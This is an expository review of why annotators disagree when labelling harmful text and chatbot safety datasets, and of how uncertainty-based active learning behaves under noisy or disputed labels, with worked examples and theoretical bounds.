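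Three or ten labels give a rough idea of how people split over a text. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected far more for *DICES Dataset* (2023). Annotators judged a chatbot's last reply in conversations where people had tried to provoke it into an unsafe answer. The larger part of the dataset has 990 conversations with about 73 safety judgements each, from 173 annotators in India and the United States. With that many judgements, an evenly split conversation has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The smaller part, DICES-350, used only annotators based in the United States.

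In DICES-350, just over 60% of the crowd's judgements were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". Trust and safety experts also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. The majority vote of about a hundred people doesn't change much from one sample of people to another, so the experts and the crowd were probably applying different standards.

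*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot that cheerfully promises to be there when the user gets back. Of 104 crowd annotators, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among Black annotators, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White annotators. At these rates, a majority vote of three Black annotators would label the reply unsafe about 78% of the time, and a majority vote of three White annotators about 30% of the time.

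The majority label can therefore depend on which annotators labeled the text. Davani and colleagues point out that two posts with the same offensive phrase can get opposite labels because different people voted on them, even if every annotator was consistent. A classifier trained on the majority labels then has to learn from contradictory examples, so human label variation becomes much like label noise.

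Homan and colleagues looked for group differences across 1,340 conversations and 252 annotators. Their statistical model gave each annotator and each conversation its own baseline, so that one very strict person or one shocking conversation would not be mistaken for a group effect. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations of the two did, as with the Group Association Index. South Asian women were more likely than White annotators of either gender to give an answer other than "safe". East Asian women's odds of giving an "unsafe" rating were slightly less than half those of White men, but this estimate rests on few people, since the East Asian group had only 24 annotators, including men. Homan and colleagues also found a strong effect of age, but they describe it inconsistently, reporting fewer "safe" ratings from older people in one place and fewer "unsafe" ratings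 in another.

### Prompts that a classifier finds hard

WildGuardMix is a dataset for training safety classifiers, and many of its prompts disguise a harmful request, for example as fiction. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six university students relabel 1,275 of these prompts without seeing the original labels. The students graded each prompt on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful", which the researchers then reduced to safe or harmful. The new label contradicted the original on 27.5% of the prompts, with 15.2% of all the prompts changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

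This rate applies only to a selected subset of WildGuardMix. The researchers trained three classifiers on part of the dataset and kept only prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. (An appendix instead describes them as prompts that a strong classifier got wrong.) Uncertainty sampling would choose much the same prompts, so the result is especially relevant to active learning.

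Many of the 27.5% of labels that the students changed may reflect ordinary disagreement about hard prompts rather than mistakes in the original labels. On 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, the students agreed with each other with a kappa of only 0.55. If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, two students disagreed on roughly 22% of prompts, which is not much less than 27.5%. The new labels seem slightly better for training. A classifier trained on them had an average F1 score of 0.811 across several tests, compared with 0.800 for one trained on the old labels for the same prompts.

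Language models used as annotators disagree too. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models label chatbot replies from the drugs, weapons and banned substances category of BeaverTails, another safety dataset. Each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20% of the samples, even when both came from the same company. The five models (GPT-4o, its smaller version and three small Qwen models) are far behind the best current ones, so the rate may well be different today.

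### Slips and unclear instructions

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on online toxicity and sorts the causes of disagreement into differences between annotators, problems with the text, unclear task descriptions and chance. It also distinguishes reducible disagreement, which shrinks when annotators get more context, expertise or time, from irreducible disagreement, which doesn't.

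Carelessness is the easiest cause to find. Of the 123 people who labelled DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These checks catch consistently careless annotators but miss a good annotator's occasional misclick. Task design can make those misclicks matter more. In DICES-350, annotators answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" meant the whole conversation was labelled unsafe. Someone who wrongly clicks "yes" 1% of the time on each question would label about 15% of safe conversations as unsafe.

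Instructions can have a much larger effect. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, one using a short definition and the other using detailed guidelines.

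| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines reduced disagreement from about 26% to 6%. A short definition made no real difference, and the group that used it disagreed about much the same tweets as the group that gave personal opinions. People seem to fall back on their own views when the rules lack detail. Annotators were randomly assigned to groups, so the result is good evidence that the instructions caused the difference, at least for these tweets and guidelines.

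Röttger and colleagues distinguish between descriptive annotation, which asks people for their own opinions, and prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a view set out in guidelines. When annotators disagree in a prescriptive task, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and the researchers accept that no guidelines can cover every case. In a descriptive task, the disagreement may be what the task was meant to record. The researchers think most datasets don't commit to either approach, so their labels are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of a policy.

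### Finding out which rules annotators follow

Oesterling and colleagues used annotator policy models to try to work out, from the labels alone, where annotators had understood a safety policy differently.

1. **List the concepts.** A language model lists words and phrases in the texts that bear on safety, and the researchers merge those that mean nearly the same thing. For BeaverTails this gave 483 concepts.
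2. **Mark the texts.** Software records which concepts occur in each text. It notes the presence of a weapon, for instance, but not whether mentioning the weapon is harmful.
3. **Model each annotator.** The researchers fit a simple model that predicts one annotator's labels from the concepts. In one version the model is a list of rules, and a text counts as unsafe if any of the rules applies.
4. **Compare.** Rules that appear in one annotator's model and not in another's indicate where the two differ.

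To test their method, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method recovered the difference. They then applied it to the human labels in DICES-350, comparing each annotator's rules with rules fitted to the expert labels. Some annotators marked conversations as unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called such replies safe. Oesterling and colleagues attribute the first pattern to a misunderstanding of the task and the other two to gaps in the policy, which did not specify whether changing the subject was good enough.

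The researchers also found differences between groups of annotators. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older annotators tended to accept it. The researchers think such differences reflect different values.

These explanations need some caution. On BeaverTails, the simple models predicted 71 to 83% of a language model's labels correctly, but any two of the language models agreed on 80 to 90% of samples, so another language model's labels would usually have predicted them better. The method can probably detect large differences like the one in the test, but its errors may hide small ones. The 123 people in the DICES analysis include the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded, so some of the odd rules may come from careless work.

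Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what annotators disagree about but not why. An annotator might flag every conversation with a harmful user because they misread the instructions or because they believe a chatbot should never chat pleasantly with such a person, and the labels would look the same either way.

### Missing context and ambiguous text

A comment telling someone to go back to a certain region could be a racist insult or travel advice. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) uses a similar example of text that people cannot judge without knowing the situation. Its two annotators discussed such cases and agreed to label them "non-harmful". The dataset therefore has a single label for each text, with no sign that neither annotator could tell whether the text was harmful.

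Annotators may also lack knowledge. One of the two did not recognise certain obscure slurs. A glossary would have helped, though a fuller conversation might not have. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar problem on crowd-work platforms, where some people pretend to live in the United States to get better-paid tasks and then misunderstand local expressions.

Other texts are ambiguous even when nothing is missing. One WildGuardMix prompt asks for a comedy sketch that seems to be about refugees but relies on misdirection, and an annotator labelled it "uncertain harmful". Ferrao and colleagues had their annotators write down what they thought the user wanted, which can help explain why labels differ. If two annotators describe the same aim but choose different labels, they disagree about what is harmful. If they describe different aims, the text probably supports both readings, or one of them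 has misread it.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides some evidence that disagreement often comes from the text itself. It compares 13 language models with human annotators in 14 studies. The models agreed with people much less on texts that divided people, and they also disagreed more with each other on those texts. If each annotator made errors at random, disagreement would not concentrate on the same texts. The paper concludes that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or the instructions. However, errors that are more common on difficult texts would produce the same pattern, for instance if people and models both struggle with slang or irony.

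### Beliefs and identities

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured people's beliefs directly, whereas most studies record only demographics. In the study, 641 people in the United States rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then filled in questionnaires about their attitudes. The table shows the correlation between people's attitudes and their average ratings of the five posts that expressed prejudice against Black people, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

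| Attitude | Rated as offensive | Rated as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Holds racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Thinks hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Thinks offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Politically conservative | −0.37 | −0.44 |

A correlation of −0.51 means that scores for racist beliefs account for about a quarter of the variation in how offensive people found the posts. Race mattered less. On a five-point scale, Black annotators rated the posts' offensiveness 3.85 on average and White annotators 3.59, and the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly. Recruiting a racially mixed group of annotators would therefore not guarantee a mix of views. The pattern was different for harmless posts in African American English. More conservative annotators and those with higher scores for racist beliefs were more likely to rate these posts as toxic.

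Because the results from so few posts might depend heavily on which ones the researchers picked, they ran a second study in which 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The links to racist beliefs and to concern about hate speech were in the same direction as in the first study, but the link to support for free speech was weaker and no longer significant for offensiveness. Neither study can prove that beliefs cause the ratings. In the study with more participants, people answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, so the ratings could also have influenced the answers.

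*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, also found that crowd-workers' demographics affected how they applied its five labels taken together. Expertise also affects labeling, but not in a consistent direction. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which amateurs were more likely than experts to call a post hate speech, whereas the DICES crowd was less likely than the experts to call a conversation unsafe.

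Disagreement that comes from annotators' beliefs can be error rather than human label variation. If a platform's policy bans a certain racist claim, an annotator who lets it through because they sincerely believe it has made an error by that standard.

### Telling errors from variation

To distinguish labelling errors from legitimate variation, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (*VariErr NLI*, 2024) had four annotators each label the same 500 sentence pairs for natural language inference and explain every label. This produced 1,933 explanations. Two months later, as Chew and colleagues describe, the same four people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing whose it was.

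If annotators reject their own earlier explanation in the second round, the label was probably an error. If they still accept it, and colleagues who chose another label accept it too, both labels are probably defensible. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether software could find the errors without this second round. GPT-4 did best among the systems they tried in 2024, but not as well as people.

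The method would be harder to apply to harmful text, because a second look is good at catching lapses but a stable misunderstanding can pass as a considered opinion. An annotator who doesn't know a slur will probably accept the same innocent explanation two months later, and so will colleagues who don't know it. The DICES annotators who judged the whole conversation instead of the reply might also have stood by their reasons.

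A considered label can also be mistaken for an error. Zhang and colleagues note that people's beliefs about toxicity change over time, so someone may reject an old label because they have changed their mind, not because it was a slip. Checking labels by other annotators' votes is no safer when the annotators come from similar backgrounds, since they may all reject a reason that makes sense to the people a post is aimed at. Explanations are not always reliable either. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often justify a choice afterwards with reasons that played no part in it. Writing the explanation while labelling, as the annotators did here, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

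For a prescriptive task, reviewers also need to see the policy, because a sensible explanation can still contradict it. Checking explanations takes a lot of work. The 500 sentence pairs required 7,732 judgements in the second round, about 15 per pair, on top of the original labels and explanations. With hate speech or descriptions of self-harm, annotators would also have to reread distressing material.

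## Why does uncertainty sampling select texts that people label inconsistently?

Uncertainty sampling selects the texts a model is least sure about, whether or not people disagree about them. It picks texts that people label inconsistently when the same feature, such as sarcasm or a slur used between friends, leaves both the model and people undecided. The WildGuardMix prompts, where students contradicted 27.5% of the labels, are an example. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, separates two ways this could hurt a classifier. The first, exposure, is that a larger share of the selected labels is wrong. The second, location, is that a wrong label does more damage near the boundary between the classes than elsewhere.

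### Exposure to errors

Let η(x) be the probability that an annotator mislabels text x, and s(x) the probability that the selection rule picks it. With averages taken over the pool, the expected share of wrong labels in a batch is

E[s(x)η(x)] / E[s(x)] = E[η(x)] + Cov(s(x), η(x)) / E[s(x)]

The term E[η(x)] is the pool's error rate, which is also the error rate to expect from random sampling. The covariance term is the amount by which the selected texts' expected error rate exceeds it. This term is zero under random noise, because η is then the same for every text, and positive if the selection rule favours texts that people tend to mislabel.

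Suppose 90% of the texts in a pool are easy and annotators mislabel 2% of them, while the other 10% are borderline and annotators mislabel 30% of them. The pool's error rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 4.8%. If uncertainty sampling selects a batch that is 80% borderline, the batch's error rate is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 24.4%. A batch of 50 then contains about 12 wrong labels, compared with two or three under random sampling. A team that estimated its annotators' error rate from a random sample would expect 4.8%, but the batch's actual rate would be about five times higher.

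The excess lasts only until the borderline texts run out. A pool of 10,000 texts has 1,000 of them, which last 25 rounds at 40 per batch. If the annotation budget covers the whole pool, the error rate is 4.8% regardless of the order in which the texts are labeled. Exposure is therefore mainly a problem for small budgets, but small budgets are the reason for using active learning.

The same arithmetic applies to human label variation. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 2% of annotators take the minority view on easy texts and 30% do on borderline ones. Two annotators will then differ on about 8% of the pool and 34% of the batch. The team will see much lower agreement in the batch and may retrain annotators who made no mistakes.

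*On Using Active Learning and Self-Training when Mining Performance Discussions* (2017) reports a similar problem with posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The seed set held clear examples, but active learning then supplied "nothing but borderline cases". After 16 rounds, two annotators agreed on only 29 of 50 posts (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.028). The project had no randomly drawn posts for comparison, and its annotation criteria had changed along the way, so the selection of posts may not account for all of the disagreement.

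*Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task* (Hachey, Alex and Becker, 2005) used a better design. Two astrophysics students marked terms such as the names of telescopes and galaxies in 1,000 randomly drawn sentences. The researchers then ranked the sentences by how much two models disagreed about them, which was the signal their active learner used. The students agreed less on the sentences at the top of the ranking. They had both labelled every sentence under the same rules, so unclear criteria can't explain the difference. The effect was weak, however, with a correlation between the students' agreement and the models' disagreement of −0.04 to −0.15, depending on the formula. In a live test, active learning matched the performance of random sampling with about 24,000 labelled words and symbols instead of 39,000, even though it selected harder sentences.

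### The location of errors

Suppose texts can be ordered by severity from 0 to 100, and the policy treats everything from 50 upwards as harmful. Texts up to 40 have been labelled harmless and texts from 64 upwards harmful, so uncertainty sampling selects a text at 52, the midpoint. Correctly labelling it harmful narrows the range for the threshold to 40–52, but labelling it harmless narrows the range to 52–64, which excludes the true threshold. A wrong label at severity 5 would do less damage, because the labels of all the neighbouring texts would contradict it.

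This argument works best for a learner that trusts every label, and most classifiers don't. When logistic regression learns from a label, the adjustment to its weights is proportional to

(p − y)x

where p is the predicted probability of harm, y is the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and x is the list of the text's features. At p = 0.5 a wrong label pulls with a strength of 0.5. If the model gives a harmless text a probability of 0.02 and an annotator calls it harmful, the pull is 0.98, almost twice as strong. The last layer of a typical neural classifier follows the same formula. So an error far from the boundary can also do a lot of damage, at least until correct labels on similar texts outweigh it.

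Another reason for doubt is that a small shift in the boundary affects few texts. Moving the threshold from 50 to 52 changes the predictions only for texts between those values. Which effect is larger has to be tested. Uy's experiment, which used artificial errors in numerical data, found no general penalty for location once exposure was matched.

### Uncertainty that more labels cannot remove

A model may predict a probability near 0.5 because it has more to learn, or because of uncertainty that more labels of the same kind can't resolve. Using an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same task from different random starting points, is one way to tell these two causes apart.

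Suppose an ensemble's average prediction is 0.5 for each of two texts. For one text, every member predicts 0.5. For the other, half the members predict 0.05 and half predict 0.95.

| Members' predictions | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average of the entropies (bits) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half 0.05, half 0.95 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Uncertainty sampling by entropy treats these texts as equally useful. But every member gives the first text roughly even odds, so a label would add little information. Half the members confidently predict one class for the second text and half confidently predict the other, so a label would show which half is wrong.

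The difference in the last column is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, made it the basis of a selection rule called BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. (The disagreement is between possible models, not between annotators.) Their aim was to pick the text whose label would most reduce uncertainty about the parameters θ. Calculating this directly would mean updating the model for every candidate text and every possible answer. They avoided that by noting that the same quantity equals

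H[y | x, D] − E[H[y | x, θ]]

where D is the labelled data, H is entropy and the average E runs over plausible values of θ. Both terms need only the current predictions. Houlsby and colleagues argue that a rule based on the first term alone can't distinguish a model's ignorance from noise in the answers, and may therefore keep querying texts near the boundary or in noisy regions.

Researchers usually call the part of the uncertainty that BALD measures epistemic, or reducible, and the rest aleatoric, or irreducible. For harmful text, whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on who supplies the labels. If crowd-workers misread a policy on half the texts of some kind, a model trained on their answers will settle at a predicted probability of 0.5 for those texts. More crowd labels won't help, but an expert who knows the policy could resolve the uncertainty. If people read a post correctly and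 still disagree, more labels can only measure the split more precisely.

The disputed posts in HateXplain look like this second case. Muhumuza and colleagues trained models on majority votes, on soft labels and on each annotator's labels separately, and none of the changes to training restored accuracy on posts that fell between hateful and offensive. The model with separate outputs for each annotator did, however, give suitably uncertain predictions for these posts.

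### How well can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes the entropy split as standard in active learning, but it has attracted a good deal of criticism, some of it about the formula. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports a 2023 finding by Wimmer and colleagues that mutual information is not highest when a model is completely ignorant. For instance, if every probability of harm from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, well below the 0.71 bits for the text that split the ensemble. The same paper cites a 2025 result by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty become almost random when the data are truly ambiguous. This second criticism is more worrying here, since BALD is supposed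 to recognise ambiguous text.

A small ensemble can produce only a few mutual information scores when its members are completely certain. Five such members can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that the gaps between possible scores also link the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the uncertainty when members are nearly certain. In their tests on images, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest models. Smaller scores need not matter to BALD, which uses only their ranking. But the ranking may also be unreliable, because the aleatoric part was often better than the epistemic part at detecting images from classes the model had never seen.

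Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, questions whether more data always reduces epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model classifies posts from two forums. On the first, labels are coin flips. On the second, every post has the same class, but the model has no information about which one. Its uncertainty about the second forum is one bit, all of it epistemic. Labels from the first forum never reduce it, while a single label from the second removes it. Active learning can pick a post from the second forum if the pool contains one. Young's results on ensembles are a more serious problem for active learning. Depending on how the members are trained, their disagreement can shrink to zero while epistemic uncertainty remains, or it can mostly reflect their random starting points. Five models that all output 0.5 may therefore lack the same information.

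On the other side, *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that mutual information has worked well in practice for active learning, but accepts that the two kinds of uncertainty often can't be cleanly separated. A high BALD score seems a reasonable sign that a text is worth labeling, but a low score is weak evidence that people disagree about it.

### How an early mistake steers later queries

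In active learning, unlike in random sampling, a wrong label affects which texts come next, because the model trained on that label selects the next batch.

An annotator wrongly labeled the text at severity 52 harmless. A learner that treats every label as correct then queries texts at 58, 55 and 53.5, in that order. It receives the correct label, "harmful", each time and settles on a threshold just above 52. It never queries the texts between 50 and 52, which it now misclassifies. Random sampling would eventually select one of them.

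A classifier that weighs labels against each other has a better chance of recovering. The three correct answers all pull the boundary back down towards 50. Answers collected near the misplaced boundary therefore also help correct it, so an isolated error may not last long.

A labelling error is harder to correct when it makes the model confident. Suppose an annotator misses a coded slur that most colleagues would have recognised and labels the post harmless. If this lowers the predicted probability of harm for similar posts from 0.5 to 0.1, uncertainty sampling stops selecting them, and the colleagues who know the slur never see one. With random sampling, annotators would continue to see such posts about as often as they occur in the data.

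Small seed sets make this worse. At the pool's error rate of 4.8%, a seed set of 20 texts has a 63% chance of containing at least one wrong label. That label is 5% of the training data, compared with 0.1% in a set of 1,000. If ten of the 20 texts are harmful, mislabelling one removes a tenth of the harmful examples the model learns from. Uncertainty sampling then uses this model to choose the next 50 texts, before other labels can outweigh the error.

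### Does model uncertainty track human difficulty?

The claim that uncertainty sampling selects texts people label inconsistently depends on the assumption that texts that are hard for the model are also hard for people. Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, trace this assumption to Du and Ling's *Active Learning with Human-Like Noisy Oracle* (2010) and build it into their own method. They allow any formula for the error rate that rises with the model's entropy and falls with the annotator's accuracy. The assumption is convenient, but errors simulated with such a formula can't test whether real annotators behave that way.

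*Agreeing to Disagree* allows a more direct test on offensive language. The researchers trained five classifiers on a general dataset of abuse and applied them to tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. Five crowd-workers then labeled 10,753 of the tweets, chosen so that the classifiers' votes were unanimous about as often as they were split. The table is calculated from the study's counts.

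| Classifiers' vote | Annotators voted 5–0 | Annotators voted 4–1 | Annotators voted 3–2 | Chance that two annotators differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 53% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| 4–1 | 36% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 3–2 | 35% | 31% | 34% | 33% |

People disagreed only about 1.4 times as much on tweets where the classifiers disagreed, and almost equally whether the classifiers split 4–1 or 3–2. *Agreeing to Disagree* reports a moderate correlation of 0.51 between agreement among the classifiers and agreement among people. That figure matches the correlation between the numbers of "offensive" votes in the two groups, which is high partly because classifiers and people often agree on which tweets are offensive. The correlation between their levels of agreement, regardless of which label won, is only about 0.16. The five classifiers were versions of one model trained on slightly different data,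 so a more varied set might have predicted people's disagreement better.

Other studies of harmful text also link annotator disagreement to classifier uncertainty. On the Gab Hate Corpus, Davani and colleagues found a moderate correlation between the two for an ordinary classifier. The correlation was stronger for models that predicted each annotator's label separately and for a model trained to predict the disagreement itself, which reached 0.47. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) also found lower model confidence on disputed texts in subjective datasets. Its model was less confident about minority labels even though it received the annotator's identity along with the text. The paper suggests that some of those labels may be mistakes, or that the model may be poor at learning minority views.

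*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) found correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 between model uncertainty and human disagreement about images. The paper emphasizes the images on which people disagreed but all eight models agreed, which made up 50.4% of a set of everyday objects and animals and 33.5% of a set of facial expressions. The first figure is less striking than it looks, because about 50 people labelled each image and a single dissenter was enough to count as disagreement. If each person made a mistake 1% of the time, people would appear to disagree on about 40% of clear images.

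For active learning, how often people disagree when models are unsure matters more than the reverse. In the facial expression data, people disagreed on 88% of the images that models disagreed on and 59% of the images that models agreed on. Models can therefore miss many of the items that people disagree on and still send annotators a batch with an unusually high rate of disagreement.

Uncertainty sampling also selects some texts that people label consistently. A text can be new to the model but obvious to people, like a plain death threat in a dialect missing from the training data. Its label is likely to be correct and to improve the model. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, annotators were unanimous on about a third of the tweets that split the classifiers most evenly. The opposite mismatch is more harmful. The model can be confident about a text that people disagree on, such as a sarcastic post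 that closely resembles ordinary praise. Uncertainty sampling leaves such posts in the pool, so nobody finds out that they are disputed.

The share of disputed texts among those selected probably grows during a project. Baumler and colleagues expect a model early in training to be unsure even about texts that people agree on, because it has seen so few examples. As it learns, it becomes confident about those texts but stays unsure about the disputed ones. If so, label quality gets worse over the rounds, and a team that audits only its first few batches will underestimate the error rate.

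## How much annotation error can active learning tolerate?

Active learning can tolerate a good deal of random error if the team can pay for extra labels, but it can't correct an error that most annotators make in the same way. Both are easiest to see in the simplest task theorists study, finding a threshold on a line.

### Finding a threshold with correct labels

Suppose again that texts lie evenly along a severity scale from 0 to 100, and that a policy treats everything above some unknown threshold as harmful. A learner whose estimate of the threshold is off by one point misclassifies 1% of texts. If every label is correct, the learner can use binary search. It gets a label for the text at 50, then for the one at 25 if the first was harmful or 75 if it was not. Each label halves the remaining range, so seven labels narrow it to less than one point (100 / 2⁷ = 0.78).

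Binary search needs about log₂(1/ε) labels to reduce the error to ε. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) notes that random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε labels, because few randomly chosen texts fall near the threshold. For an error of 0.1%, binary search needs about ten labels and random sampling needs roughly a thousand.

Most tasks are less favourable, even with perfect labels. Suppose the policy bans only a narrow band of texts, from 50 to 51. Until a query lands inside the band, every answer is "harmless" and gives almost no information about where the band is. The learner may need around 100 labels to find it, about as many as with random sampling. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) reviews results showing that, with clean labels, active learning has essentially no worst-case advantage for intervals like this one and for many other families of classifiers.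 A rare new kind of abuse poses a similar problem, which is one reason Kirk and colleagues used keywords to find their seed set.

### Random errors

Now suppose annotators give the wrong answer with probability η on every text. Plain binary search fails quickly, because after one wrong answer it discards the half of the range that contains the threshold. With η = 0.2, the chance that all seven answers are correct is 0.8⁷ = 21%.

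If the learner can get several independent answers about the same text, for example from different annotators, it can take a majority vote at each step. After m answers, the correct class leads by m(1 − 2η) votes on average, with random variation of about √m. The majority is therefore reliable only when m is well above 1/(1 − 2η)². The table shows how many answers each step needs for a 95% chance that all seven majority votes are correct.

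| Error rate η | 1/(1 − 2η)² | Answers per step | Labels for seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 7 | 49 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 13 | 91 |
| 30% | 6.3 | about 35 | about 245 |
| 40% | 25 | about 150 | about 1,050 |

A learner can save some of these labels by stopping each vote once one class is far enough ahead. The number of labels needed still rises steeply as η approaches one half, where the answers carry no information.

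Random sampling also needs more labels when there is noise. Diochnos's bound for random samples contains the same factor, 1/(1 − 2η)², so random noise increases the number of labels both methods need by roughly the same proportion, and active learning keeps most of its relative advantage. The result is similar for thresholds under bounded noise. In Hanneke and Yang's bounds, the number of labels active learning needs still grows only with powers of log(1/ε), while random sampling still needs on the order of 1/ε labels.

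### When the same wrong answer comes back

Majority voting can correct an error only if a second answer can differ from the first. If one annotator labels everything and misreads a text, that person may well give the same label when asked again. Hanneke and Yang study an extreme case in which each text has one fixed label, so repeating a request adds no information.

Hanneke and Yang have the learner ask about neighbouring texts instead of asking about the same text again. The learner divides the texts into small groups whose members probably belong to the same class, requests labels for several members of a group, and gives the whole group the majority label. This recovers the benefit of repeated answers, but Hanneke and Yang expect their methods to need a very large number of unlabelled examples. With 1,000 texts along the 100-point severity scale, 13 neighbours cover only 1.3 points, so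 few groups contain the threshold. At an error rate of 40%, however, the learner would need about 150 neighbours, which cover 15 points, and a group that wide near the threshold is likely to mix harmful and harmless texts.

Labels on neighbouring texts help only if annotators' errors on them are independent. If the texts between 50 and 55 all contain a coded slur that most annotators miss, the neighbours' labels will contain the same error, and the learner will set its threshold at 55.

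### When even the best classifier is often wrong

The results for thresholds assume that, apart from annotation errors, some threshold classifies every text correctly. The agnostic setting drops this assumption and allows any pattern of labels. Let ν be the error rate of the best available classifier, measured against the labels people give. ν includes errors due to annotators' mistakes, their differences of judgement, and whatever the model is too simple to capture. The learner aims for an error rate within ε of ν.

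Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, cite a result that Kääriäinen proved in 2006. For any family of classifiers there is a task on which every active learner needs a number of labels of order

ν² / ε²

Beygelzimer and colleagues strengthened this lower bound to dν²/ε², where d measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The corresponding figure for random sampling is dν/ε². Active learning can therefore reduce the number of labels on such a task by a factor of up to about 1/ν. Halving ε quadruples ν²/ε², unlike the logarithm for clean thresholds.

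The task in their proof resembles content moderation. When ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, about 76% of comments have an obvious label, which annotators always get right. The other 24% fall into several kinds, and for each kind, 58% of answers favour one class and 42% the other. The learner has to find the majority class for each kind, which takes on the order of a hundred labels because the margin is so small. An active learner can skip the obvious comments, whereas random sampling uses 76% of its labels on them and so needs about four times as many. But the active learner still needs on the order of a hundred labels for each disputed kind, whichever comments it chooses.

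These bounds can be used to estimate how much human label variation limits the savings from active learning. When Röttger and colleagues asked annotators for their personal opinion of tweets, two annotators disagreed about 26% of the time. A classifier that always predicted the majority view would contradict a randomly chosen annotator on between 15% and 26% of tweets, depending on how the disagreement was spread. With detailed guidelines, disagreement was 6%, and the range is 3% to 6%. If ν takes these values, the largest saving from active learning in the worst case is roughly four- to sixfold for personal opinions and 16- to 30-fold with guidelines. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, since the bounds leave out constant factors and a real classifier would have a higher error rate than this ideal one.

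### Milder kinds of noise

The worst case has many texts on which people are almost evenly split. If such texts are uncommon, active learning can do better. Researchers often express this with Tsybakov's noise condition, which limits the share of texts whose split is within γ of 50/50. The limit is proportional to

γ^(α/(1 − α))

where α is between 0 and 1, and a higher α means fewer near-even splits. At α = 1/2 the exponent is 1, so halving γ also halves the limit. For instance, texts with a majority of at most 55% could be only half as common as the limit allows for texts with a majority of at most 60%.

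Castro and Nowak (2008), among others, developed active learning methods for noisy labels like these. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (Hanneke, 2011) gave conditions under which active learning improves much faster than random sampling. The table shows how the number of labels needed to learn a threshold grows as the learner's error rate approaches the best possible rate. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, except where the logarithm is the main term.

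| Labels | Random sampling | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
| Error rate below a fixed limit under one half | 1/ε | powers of log(1/ε) |
| Tsybakov noise with α = 1/2 | 1/ε^1.5 | 1/ε |
| Best classifier errs at rate ν | ν/ε² | ν²/ε² |

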